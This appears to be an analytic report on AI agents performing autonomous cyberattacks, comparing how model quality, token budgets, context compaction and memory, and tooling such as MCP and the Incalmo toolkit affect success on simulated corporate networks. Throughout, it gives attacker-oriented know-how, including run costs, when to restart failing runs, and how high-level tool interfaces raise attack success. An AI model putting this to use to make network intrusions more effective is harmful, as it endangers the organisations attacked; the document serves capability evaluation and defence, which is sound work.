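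GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra improved only on speed and cost, with a median successful run that took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

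All three models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. These conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-defended company, but they don't explain the difference between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network.

With everything else fixed, replacing the model raised the success rate from zero to 100%, but this doesn't establish that the model was the limiting factor. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. If it did, a longer loop (L) or better tool access (T) would have produced some of the same gain, and we would need to know how much. AISI also plans to test other laboratories'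 models on Zero Energy, which would allow a comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4.

### What "reasoning" covers

Anthropic's term "intelligence", or reasoning, covers several abilities. One is security knowledge, such as knowing how a type of flaw works or which versions of a program contain it. Another is inference over several steps, such as combining clues from two machines to work out how a third checks passwords. A model also has to recognise when an attempt has failed, as the 32-step example showed.

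Knowledge helps a lot on ExploitBench, where Astra replaced one flaw with another from memory. OpenAI's newer test rules out knowledge of the specific flaws, but not of V8 or exploitation in general. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on that test therefore can't come from remembering the answers, though it could still come from knowing more about how such flaws usually work.

Zero Energy provides the best evidence of inference. AISI said the successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. They also built and repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges. It described this behaviour rather than measuring it, but the models probably did not solve the range by recalling a known solution, because AISI had not designed one.

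There is less evidence on how well models recognise failure. OpenAI says its training teaches models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but it doesn't report how often Astra notices a failed attempt. CyScenarioBench requires models to recover from failures partway through an attack. Its scores also depend on planning and technical skill, so the rise from 27% to 59% could come from any of the three.

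Irregular's short tasks offer a rough way to separate these. Suppose, for illustration, that a CyScenarioBench attack consists of ten steps, each about as hard as one short task. On the short tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% at finding and exploiting flaws and 94% at network attacks. At those rates, it would complete all ten steps between 20% (0.85^10) and 54% (0.94^10) of the time. Its actual CyScenarioBench score, 27%, is within that range, so limited skill at individual steps could explain all of its failures.

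This explanation doesn't work for Astra, which scored 100% on both kinds of short task. By the same calculation it should have completed every attack, but it completed only 59%. Real steps may be harder than the short tasks, and some may require evading detection, at which Astra was still weak. Any failures these don't explain probably come from trouble planning a long attack or recovering when something goes wrong. Better technical skill might have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score a lot, but on these figures it would help Astra much less.

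### A new model also brings new habits

The model accounts for the difference in success in all of these comparisons, but that doesn't show that better reasoning caused it, because developers now also train models to work in loops and use tools. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims leading results in computer use, browsing and software engineering as well as cybersecurity. It credits years of work on several stages of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process reinforces what succeeds. A model that has practised on thousands of long tasks may be better at staying on course and calling tools correctly, even if it understands security no better than before.

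To make the problem precise, write the model as M = (r, p, u), where r is its reasoning, p its trained persistence and u its skill with tools. AISI's fixed scaffold and token cap hold L and T constant, but a change of model alters r, p and u together. The experiment therefore measures:

S((r′, p′, u′), L, T) − S((r, p, u), L, T)

To isolate reasoning, it would have to measure:

S((r′, p, u), L, T) − S((r, p, u), L, T)

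No available model combines Astra's reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol's habits, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of habits. The experiment by Bouchari and colleagues, which replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in an unchanged scaffold, has the same weakness.

Which of the three improvements produces the gain hardly matters for decisions about access to a stronger model, because access provides all three together. It matters much more for predicting what attackers could do with an older model. If the gain comes mostly from persistence, a better scaffold might supply some of it to a model that anyone can download, but a scaffold is less likely to make up for a difference in reasoning.

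The existing studies give some reason to doubt that persistence explains most of the gain. Horizons rose quickly under AISI's token cap, and Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer V8 flaws with far fewer tokens. If newer models succeeded mainly because they kept going longer, they should use more tokens, and the cap would limit their advantage. However, a model that writes less per action can take more actions under the same cap. The evidence also doesn't count against skill with tools as an explanation, because fewer wasted tool calls would save tokens too.

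On Irregular's short tasks, Astra got better at finding and exploiting flaws but not at evading detection. A general improvement in handling tools should have helped at least a little with both, so the gain looks more like specific technical ability. This evidence is weak because there were only 22 short tasks in total. Evasion may also be a special case, since an agent often can't tell whether anyone has noticed it and so gets little feedback to learn from.

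A test that involves more reading than acting should depend less on persistence and tools. The security firm XBOW reports, in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when Mythos Preview had the source code. If Opus 4.6 also had the code, the newer model's advantage grew when there was more to read. This is consistent with better reasoning or knowledge, although searching a large program also takes some persistence.

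A model can catch up with another on single tasks and still be behind on whole attacks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on its longer cyber ranges. If the narrow tasks mostly measure knowledge and short-range inference, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are roughly equal in these, and something else made the difference on the ranges. It may have been persistence, the use of a crowded context window, or inference over more steps than the narrow tasks require.

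AISI, OpenAI and Irregular all replaced the whole model at once. Researchers could separate the effect of reasoning from that of trained persistence and tool use more directly by dividing the work between two models. The stronger model would read the results and propose the next step, while the weaker one would operate the tools and decide when to continue, and then the models would swap roles. If most of the stronger model's gain remained when it only gave advice, reasoning would be the likely cause, but if most of the gain disappeared, the likely cause would be trained persistence and tool use.

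## How much do longer runs and memory change?

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, is the best test of what a longer run adds, because the agent has to carry out a whole attack and can use up to 100 million tokens. The range simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate subnets. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and analyse a compiled program. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

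AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ten runs each. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times, making it the first model to finish. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of its ten runs in AISI's first report, but AISI's later post gives three. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts GPT-5.5's average at around 22 steps, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

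Ten runs are too few to make much of these differences. If two equally good models finished nine of 20 runs between them, they would split the successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. Results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, are further evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. It completed the range in three of ten attempts. No model had done so when GPT-5.5 tried and failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

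By the summer, an open-weight model could also finish The Last Ones. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished one run in ten.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
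| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not published | 6 of 10 |
| Best US models, August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The completion rates are lower than these averages would suggest. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first step the agent couldn't complete, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs, one that averaged 22 about 46%, and one that averaged 28.5 about 80%. Opus 4.6, the first Mythos Preview and the best US models all finished a smaller share of their runs than that. The samples are small, but the pattern suggests a few of the later steps are much harder than the rest. More tokens help at such a step only if the model eventually finds a way through.

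*RangeFactory* (2026) also found, on a much larger set of networks, that agents are substantially better at breaking into the first machines than at sustaining an attack across several sections of a network. The paper describes software that automatically assembles ranges from small vulnerable systems, which the researchers used to build 1,148 ranges around 287 different attack chains. In each range, an agent must use one compromised machine to reach the next section of the network.

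### Neither is enough alone

No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Together with the results at 100 million tokens, this gives something close to the four-way comparison that defines complements, with weaker and stronger models each tested on small and large token budgets.

| Runs finished | Under 30 million tokens | Up to 100 million tokens |
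|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | none | 6 of 10 |

A longer run gains nothing for Opus 4.6, where S(M, L′, T) − S(M, L, T) is zero, but gains 0.6 for Mythos Preview, where the difference is S(M′, L′, T) − S(M′, L, T). The better model also gains nothing if its budget stays under 30 million tokens. So whether the model or the run length is the constraint on this range depends on what the attacker already has. Someone with Opus 4.6 and a large budget needs a better model, while someone with Mythos Preview and 10 million tokens needs a longer run.

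Counting only finished attacks misses a lot of partial progress. AISI's chart of average steps shows that models got further with larger budgets, including models that never finished. An attacker who wants passwords from the first few machines may be satisfied long before step 32, so a longer run with Opus 4.6 would be useful to them.

The 30-million-token minimum also means that a budget of 100 million tokens is enough for one full attempt, but if it were split into ten attempts of 10 million, none would finish. McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Splitting the budget ten ways raised the chance of at least one success by 28 percentage points on medical questions. On software repairs it added only 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Repairing software is more like hacking than answering medical questions is,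 because the agent works in an environment that changes as it acts and has to start over with each new attempt.

### Measuring the value of more tokens

McFadyen and colleagues combined three simple techniques to test how much a fixed token budget understates what models can do. They raised the budget (to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt in their main experiment), used context compaction, and let models submit up to 999 answers in one run. A second model ended the run if it judged that three answers in a row were the same.

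The hacking results come from data that AISI had collected earlier by nearly the same method, with ten models on the CTFs and five on The Last Ones. Because these models only partly overlap with those in the main experiment, the results are better for comparing budgets within hacking than for comparing hacking with other fields.

The basic measure is a *cumulative success curve*, y(t), the share of runs that have succeeded within t tokens. For The Last Ones, y(t) is the average share of the 32 steps completed. The curve never falls, because a run that has succeeded stays successful. If it is still rising when the tokens run out, the final score understates what the model could do with more tokens.

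To judge whether a curve is still rising, they compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The measure g is the gain in success rate from the last doubling of tokens, divided by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.3. This expresses the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model's success rate rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million, g is about 10. McFadyen and colleagues count growth as weak when g is below 1.

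All ten models were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million tokens, but the threshold for counting as improving is very low. Five runs at each of 71 tasks make 355 runs, so one late success adds 0.28 points to the score and gives a g of 0.94. Two late successes are enough to pass. By itself, the result shows only that at least two of each model's runs succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens.

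There is better evidence that the late gains matter. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with Irregular from March 2026, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success grew by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. To show how much a small budget can understate a model's ability, AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, longer runs would keep helping, but the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

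On The Last Ones, three of the five models (GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) were still improving at 100 million tokens. The threshold for improvement is even lower here, since one extra step in one of five runs gives a g of about 2. By this formula, a model has levelled off only if none of its runs completed another step after the first 50 million tokens, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

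Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low number of steps, its apparent capability floor, while Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. Mythos Preview's plateau is partly unavoidable, because a run that has completed all 32 steps can't improve. But the runs that didn't finish stopped making progress with tens of millions of tokens left, so the token budget was probably no longer limiting them. The first version of Mythos Preview, by contrast, was still improving at 100 million tokens.

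Agents in the CTF and range runs received a signal when they succeeded, which a real target wouldn't provide. This matters less for The Last Ones, where agents received no signals of partial progress and had to decide for themselves whether each intermediate step had worked. On a CTF, the signal covers the whole task, so the results could overstate more seriously what an agent would do alone.

### Running longer and getting nowhere

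Longer runs help only models that can use the extra time. AISI found that, until late 2025, many models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly over long stretches, so giving them more tokens mostly increased the cost. Models released from November 2025 onwards could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

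The CTF curves fit this history. Once a model begins to solve tasks, the slope of its curve measures how much it gains from each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared the ten models' slopes, and in nearly every pair the newer model had the steeper curve. AISI cannot say precisely how much of this comes from the models rather than the scaffold, but it used the same type of scaffold for old and new models, so the difference between them is more likely to come from the models.

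The clearest example of models running out of ideas comes from outside hacking, in the software repairs of SWE-Bench Pro. Models that were told whether each answer was right eventually succeeded in 68.7% of runs. In 31.0%, they kept giving effectively the same wrong answer, despite being told it was wrong, until the second model stopped them. They ran out of tokens in only 0.3%, so a larger budget could have rescued very few of the failed runs.

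TerminalBench tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands, are closer to hacking. On these tasks, 13.2% of runs with the same feedback ended because the tokens ran out, and 21.0% ended in repetition. Models got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting within five submissions when the feedback told them whether they were right, but needed 14 without it. An attacker without a reliable way to check results may therefore need a much longer run to get most of the benefit.

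### Longer tasks, larger budgets

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. For each of 78 CTFs and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would need, and fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

As a rough check, if The Last Ones, a 20-hour attack, needs at least 30 million tokens, a one-hour task should need between 1.5 and 3.7 million. That agrees with AISI's remark that an hour-long task takes millions. AISI's other examples are harder to reconcile with its own fit. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens and a week's work at billions, roughly a millionfold increase. But a week has only about 10,000 minutes, even counting nights, so with an exponent of 1 or less, the tokens could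 grow by a factor of 10,000 at most. The examples are best taken as very loose orders of magnitude.

Long tasks need the most tokens, so a tight token cap cuts them off first and shortens the measured time horizon. AISI estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the best models' 80% time horizon on its narrow cyber tasks from about two hours to about 14 hours. For one other recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

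The token cap also affects how fast the best models appear to improve. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. AISI's reported 4.7-month doubling time for hacking came from runs with the smaller cap, so it probably understates how quickly models have improved for an attacker who can pay for long runs.

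The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite, so the size of the increase from two hours is uncertain. The results on The Last Ones point in the same direction.

### Harder tasks, steadier results and fewer tokens

A newer model could score higher because it solves new tasks, solves the old ones more often, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes more tasks under the cap. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its runs, which excludes single lucky successes. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. *Efficiency* is how many tokens it writes to solve them.

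For the CTFs, the oldest model tested was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the newest was Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Between the two, the chance that a CTF of average difficulty was within reach rose by an estimated 49 percentage points, and the success rate on tasks within reach rose by an estimated 22 points. Both gains were concentrated on the harder tasks.

The researchers concluded that, across all the benchmarks, newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving tasks more reliably. Efficiency improved less consistently, but it improved more in hacking than in any other field they measured. The newest model needed about 75% fewer output tokens than the oldest to solve a CTF within its ability. Since newer models also solve harder tasks, the fairer comparison covers the 27 CTFs that all ten models could solve, where the reduction was about 60%.

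This complicates comparisons between models at a fixed token cap. If a new model needs 40% of the tokens an older one needed, 50 million tokens take it about as far as 125 million would have taken the older model. AISI's cap counts both input and output tokens, so the true ratio may differ. Still, a more efficient model can do more work under the same cap, and some of the gain from a better model comes from this efficiency.

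The averages also hide reversals. On roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors.

### What a summary loses

The model rereads the record of the run so far at every turn, and those tokens also count toward a budget of 100 million. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers to show how a run uses its tokens.

Compacting the record lets an agent make long runs within the limits of both its context window and its token budget. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and that the scaffold compacts the record at 130,000 tokens, leaving a summary of 10,000. The agent then gets 60 turns between compactions. It reads about 70,000 tokens per turn on average, or 4.2 million per cycle, so a budget of 100 million tokens covers about 24 cycles, or roughly 1,430 turns. Without compaction, the record of that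 many turns would grow to almost 2.9 million tokens, far more than a context window of 200,000 can hold. Even if it did fit, rereading it at every turn would use about two billion tokens.

A detail from the first cycle is available in the last only if all 23 summaries in between keep it. If each summary keeps a given detail 99% of the time, the detail reaches the last cycle 79% of the time. At 95% per summary, that falls to 31%.

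The model also has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. A service that looked useless at turn 40 may become the way forward if the agent finds a password for it at turn 900. A summary could also leave out that a finding was uncertain, so that the agent later treats a guessed login as confirmed. In the 32-step example, the agent would no longer have any chance of noticing that failure.

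Persistent memory, such as GTG-1002's notes, avoids repeated summarizing, because a password saved in a file stays the same however many times the scaffold compacts the record. But the agent has to write the note and later remember to read it. If it saves a mistake, the mistake persists too.

McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in every run on The Last Ones, together with the larger budgets, so their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the budgets. Researchers have tested memory separately in another hacking agent, PentestGPT v2.

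GLM-5.2's results show how hard it is to tell a memory problem from a lack of skill. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones on slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI says this kind of result can't show whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long attack. Evaluators could test this by starting a fresh run at step 11 with accurate notes on everything the agent needs from the earlier steps. If GLM-5.2 then got through, the length of the run had been the problem; otherwise, the step was probably too hard for it.

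### What a long run costs

Long runs are cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. On AISI's CTFs with a cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A lone criminal could pay for many runs at these prices, so money is unlikely to limit the length of a run for an attack of this size.

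Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This measure matters to attackers who can try more than once. It is high when each run has a very small budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. Past the lowest point, an attacker would do better to abandon a failing run and start another.

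Kimi K3, for example, finished The Last Ones once in ten runs. If its true success rate is 10% and each run is independent, 22 runs give it about a 90% chance of finishing at least once. One Opus 4.6 run costs as much as about 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek got less far on average than Sonnet 4.5, and the extra runs would help little if they all stalled at the same step.

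## How much do tools and tool protocols change?

People use "tool access" to mean three things: the programs an attack needs, such as a network scanner; an interface that lets the model use those programs reliably; and a standard way for developers to connect programs to the model. Bouchari and colleagues' agents lacked a program, the browser. Anthropic's software-repair agent needed a better interface, and GTG-1002 put its own work into connecting programs to the model. Agents also need permission to reach a network, which no tool can supply.

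With models up to mid-2025, the interface made a very large difference. In one experiment, changing it raised the same model's successes from 3 to 37 out of 40 simulated networks. There is much less evidence that a standard for connecting tools helps an attacker, beyond saving some programming.

### How MCP connects a model to tools

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The *host* is the application a person uses. The host also assembles the text for the model and interprets the model's replies, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025). The *server* is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host runs a *client* that handles messages between the host and that server.

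The client first requests a list of tools from the server. *MCPGuard* (2025) explains that the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The host gives this list to the model along with the user's request. When the model makes a tool call, the client passes it to the server, which runs the tool. The model works from the description alone, so a developer can add a tool without changing the model or the host.

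Before MCP, each pairing of an AI application with a tool could need its own custom adapter. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one piece of connecting software, so *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) estimates the total as roughly the number of applications plus the number of tools. Five applications and 40 tools would need about 45 pieces instead of up to 200.

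An attacker who uses a single application needs no less software with the standard, because 40 tools take 40 adapters without it and 41 pieces of software with it. The attacker saves work by reusing servers, for example by connecting one that someone has already published for a scanner. The attacker can also keep the same servers after switching to another model, which would help a group whose provider had closed its accounts, as Anthropic closed GTG-1002's.

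### Does MCP add anything to a command line?

In principle, MCP adds no capability that a command line lacks. An MCP server is a program, so an agent that can run any program can do whatever the server does, provided it has the same passwords and network connections. But an agent with no command line, such as a chatbot in a desktop application, may be able to act only through an MCP server.

The command line and MCP each have advantages. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a command line gives a model everything the machine can do, while MCP exposes only the operations a developer has declared. Models have also seen millions of example commands in training, but must learn an unfamiliar MCP tool from its description during the run. The paper concludes that, as of mid-2026, models are still significantly more accurate with commands they already know.

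The paper argues for MCP on the grounds of access control and record-keeping, because an organisation can decide who may use each tool and log every call. An attacker has little use for either, but MCP's more predictable error handling could matter more to them. A command prints text that the model has to interpret, and a small change in that text can make the next command give a wrong answer with no error message. In the 32-step example, unnoticed failures like this ruined most attacks.

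MCP can also shorten a long run, because its tool descriptions take up 100 to 55,000 tokens of the context window. The 100-million-token run in the earlier example covered about 1,430 turns, with 23 compactions. If every turn also included 55,000 tokens of descriptions, the same budget would cover about 1,030 turns, with about 31 compactions. An attacker would do better to connect only a few tools at a time.

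*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026), a controlled study of command-line and MCP interfaces, cites another comparison whose title begins "The scaffolding matters more than the interface". That comparison used seven scaffolds and five models but only one software task, so it is weak evidence about hacking. Its conclusion is still plausible if both interfaces give the model the same low-level operations.

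A general-purpose agent with a command line can already do a lot for an unskilled person. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of CTFs that people without a security background could not all solve in eight hours with the best chatbots of August 2025. Novices who can install Claude Code can now solve every one in less than an hour. The models have also improved since August 2025, so the command line probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

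### Incalmo

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that tools can be the constraint. The paper, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic first posted in January 2025 and have since expanded, describes 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The agent has to steal data in ten of them and take full control of important machines in the other 30. One network copies that of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. In 2017, attackers entered Equifax through a flaw that had been public for two months, found passwords on a web server and used them to steal data from 48 databases.

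The researchers first tried existing attack systems on ten of the networks. The best system gave a model a plain command line and instructions that the researchers had written with an expert. With Claude Sonnet 4, it got some of the data in two networks. A popular open-source agent with a library of low-level MCP tools got no data. Caldera, a conventional attack program with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, also failed. So a large collection of tools was not enough, whether a model ran them one command at a time or a fixed program chose among them.

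The researchers then examined the best system's logs from the two networks where it did best. Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out 6–41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. The 47–90% range probably makes the models look worse than they were. The researchers checked for alternative solutions, but they counted commands outside any known solution as irrelevant, and human experts in an unfamiliar network also try things that lead nowhere.

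Incalmo changes what the model has to write. The model plans the attack with five high-level actions:

- scan a network
- move to another machine
- gain higher privileges on a machine
- search a machine for information
- copy data out of the network

Conventional programs carry out each action, choosing the commands and, if needed, a ready-made exploit. A database stores what the agent has discovered, a route finder works out possible paths through the network, and a control server maintains access to compromised machines.

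Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with the plain command line on all 40 networks, using Sonnet 4 for both. Each system had five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network. In their results, a critical asset is an important machine or set of data.

| Result with Sonnet 4 | Command line | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Got at least one critical asset in at least one attempt | 3 of 40 networks | 37 of 40 |
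| Got at least one in all five attempts | none | 28 of 40 |
| Got every critical asset, over all attempts | none | 9 of 40 |

With the model held fixed, the share of networks in which the agent succeeded rose by 85 percentage points. The test for success was equally lenient for both systems, since one asset in one of five attempts was enough. Successful attacks took 12–54 minutes and cost at most $15.

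Agents using Incalmo also needed far fewer tokens than agents on AISI's ranges. Sonnet 4 read about 270,000 tokens per attack on average, whereas no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The networks and goals differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an interface that hides most of the low-level output should reduce the number of tokens an agent needs.

### Which part of Incalmo made the difference?

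Singer and colleagues tried ten models as the planner on the original ten networks. These were Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4; OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 and 2 and Gemini Pro 1.5 and 2.5. Every model succeeded in at least six networks, and the best succeeded in nine. Between them, the smaller models with Incalmo succeeded in nine networks, compared with two for the larger models with a command line. The researchers concluded that Incalmo's abstractions mattered more than model size.

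That conclusion probably holds only above some minimum level of model ability. Singer and colleagues also tried Incalmo with open-weight models and got no meaningful results. They could not test OpenAI's reasoning models because the models' safeguards blocked the attacks, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a much stronger model would have gained.

The most informative ablation replaced the five high-level actions with 19 low-level ones, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw. These were similar to the steps that Incalmo's own programs use. The models could still query the database and the route finder, but none of the ten succeeded in any of the ten networks. In this experiment, the models had working exploits but lacked the right interface. The fixed menu of small actions was, if anything, worse than the plain command line.

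One likely reason is that the model has fewer decisions to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes the right choice 95% of the time and that one wrong choice ruins the attack. An attack that takes 100 decisions would succeed 0.6% of the time. If each high-level action reliably handled ten of those decisions, the model would have only ten to make, and the attack would succeed 60% of the time. Real attacks tolerate more mistakes, but a high-level interface should help most when the attack is long and the model is fairly good at each step.

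When models kept the high-level actions but lost access to the database and the route finder, they succeeded on one to five fewer of the ten networks, depending on the model. The database is a form of persistent memory, and the route finder replaces some of the model's reasoning. Part of Incalmo's advantage therefore comes from better memory (L) or from reasoning that programmers have moved into software, rather than from tools in the narrow sense.

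Singer and colleagues also replaced Incalmo's conventional programs with agents running Sonnet 3.5. When agents replaced all five programs, the system failed in all three test networks. When an agent replaced only one, the system could succeed in all three, depending on which program it was. For example, an agent handled the move to another machine well enough. So the model could do some of the jobs but couldn't sustain the whole attack. Each agent had at most ten turns per job, so more turns might have helped.

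Incalmo's failures suggest a limit in the models. In the three networks where it got no assets, the attack required scans from both outside and inside the network. The models did not seem to infer that a scan from a new position could reveal different machines, although Incalmo gave them an action for such scans. In other networks, the models took one asset and stopped, without querying the route finder for more.

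The networks had no defenders and contained only known flaws. The same researchers built the toolkit and the test, so the toolkit may suit these networks unusually well. Anthropic acknowledged that some tools in an earlier version were made with the test scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. The 85-point gain is therefore probably larger than the toolkit would produce on a typical company's network. PentestGPT v2's developers have since ablated the tool layer in a different agent.

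### Newer models with standard tools

In June 2025, Anthropic summarised results from six models on the ten original networks. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, the only success was Claude Sonnet 3.5 copying a single file from one network.

A few months later, Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on nine of these ranges without Incalmo. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the models had improved enough to work with just a command line on Kali Linux, a version of Linux with common security tools installed. At least one model got a critical asset in only four of the nine ranges. Sonnet 4.5 consistently did better than Sonnet 4, and it was the first model to succeed on a network with 15 vulnerable web servers.

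In early 2026, Anthropic published a closer comparison on the Equifax range.

| Model | Tools | Result on the Equifax range |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | Command line | Searched its own machine, never scanned the target network and gave up |
| Sonnet 3.5 | Incalmo | Stole data from all 48 databases |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Command line | Succeeded in 2 of 5 trials |

A newer model, Sonnet 4.5, could sometimes succeed with standard tools alone. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it succeeded on "a minority of the networks" without the custom toolkit. Schneier, a security expert, added that models were improving at this faster than he had expected.

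Sonnet 4.5 immediately identified the vulnerable web application and its flaw, and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. Anthropic inferred that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning for the attack, because it succeeded when Incalmo handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge. The ablation by Singer and colleagues suggests that older models lacked more than knowledge. Sonnet 3.5 was among the models that received working exploits as low-level actions, and it still failed in every network. It probably also had trouble organising many small steps. Another sign of this is that it gave up on the Equifax range before scanning the network.

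The newer model's skills may partly come from specialised training. Anthropic had a small team improve Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities and to test simulated infrastructure for weaknesses. The team chose these skills because defenders need them, and it avoided training that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. But testing a network for weaknesses involves much of the same work as attacking it. The improvement on the ranges therefore doesn't show how quickly a model without this training would have stopped needing the toolkit.

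### How far a better model replaces a toolkit

The two sets of results are consistent if a purpose-built interface substitutes for skills the model lacks. In that case, the toolkit should add less to a better model. Anthropic's comparison on the Equifax range doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't include Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo. But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 40% of trials with a command line, so a toolkit could have added at most 60 percentage points, compared with up to 100 for a model that always fails with a command line.

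Sonnet 4.5 could make no meaningful progress on five of the nine ranges without the toolkit, so the toolkit may have lost none of its value there. With a command line, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on at most four of the nine, while each of the ten older models that Singer and colleagues tested with Incalmo had succeeded on at least six of ten. An attacker on these networks in late 2025 would therefore still have done better with an old model and a good toolkit than with Sonnet 4.5 and a command line. But the better model can apply its skill more generally, as Anthropic noted in the system card. A toolkit works only where its programmers have provided the right actions, while a model with a command line can try to attack any system it can reach.

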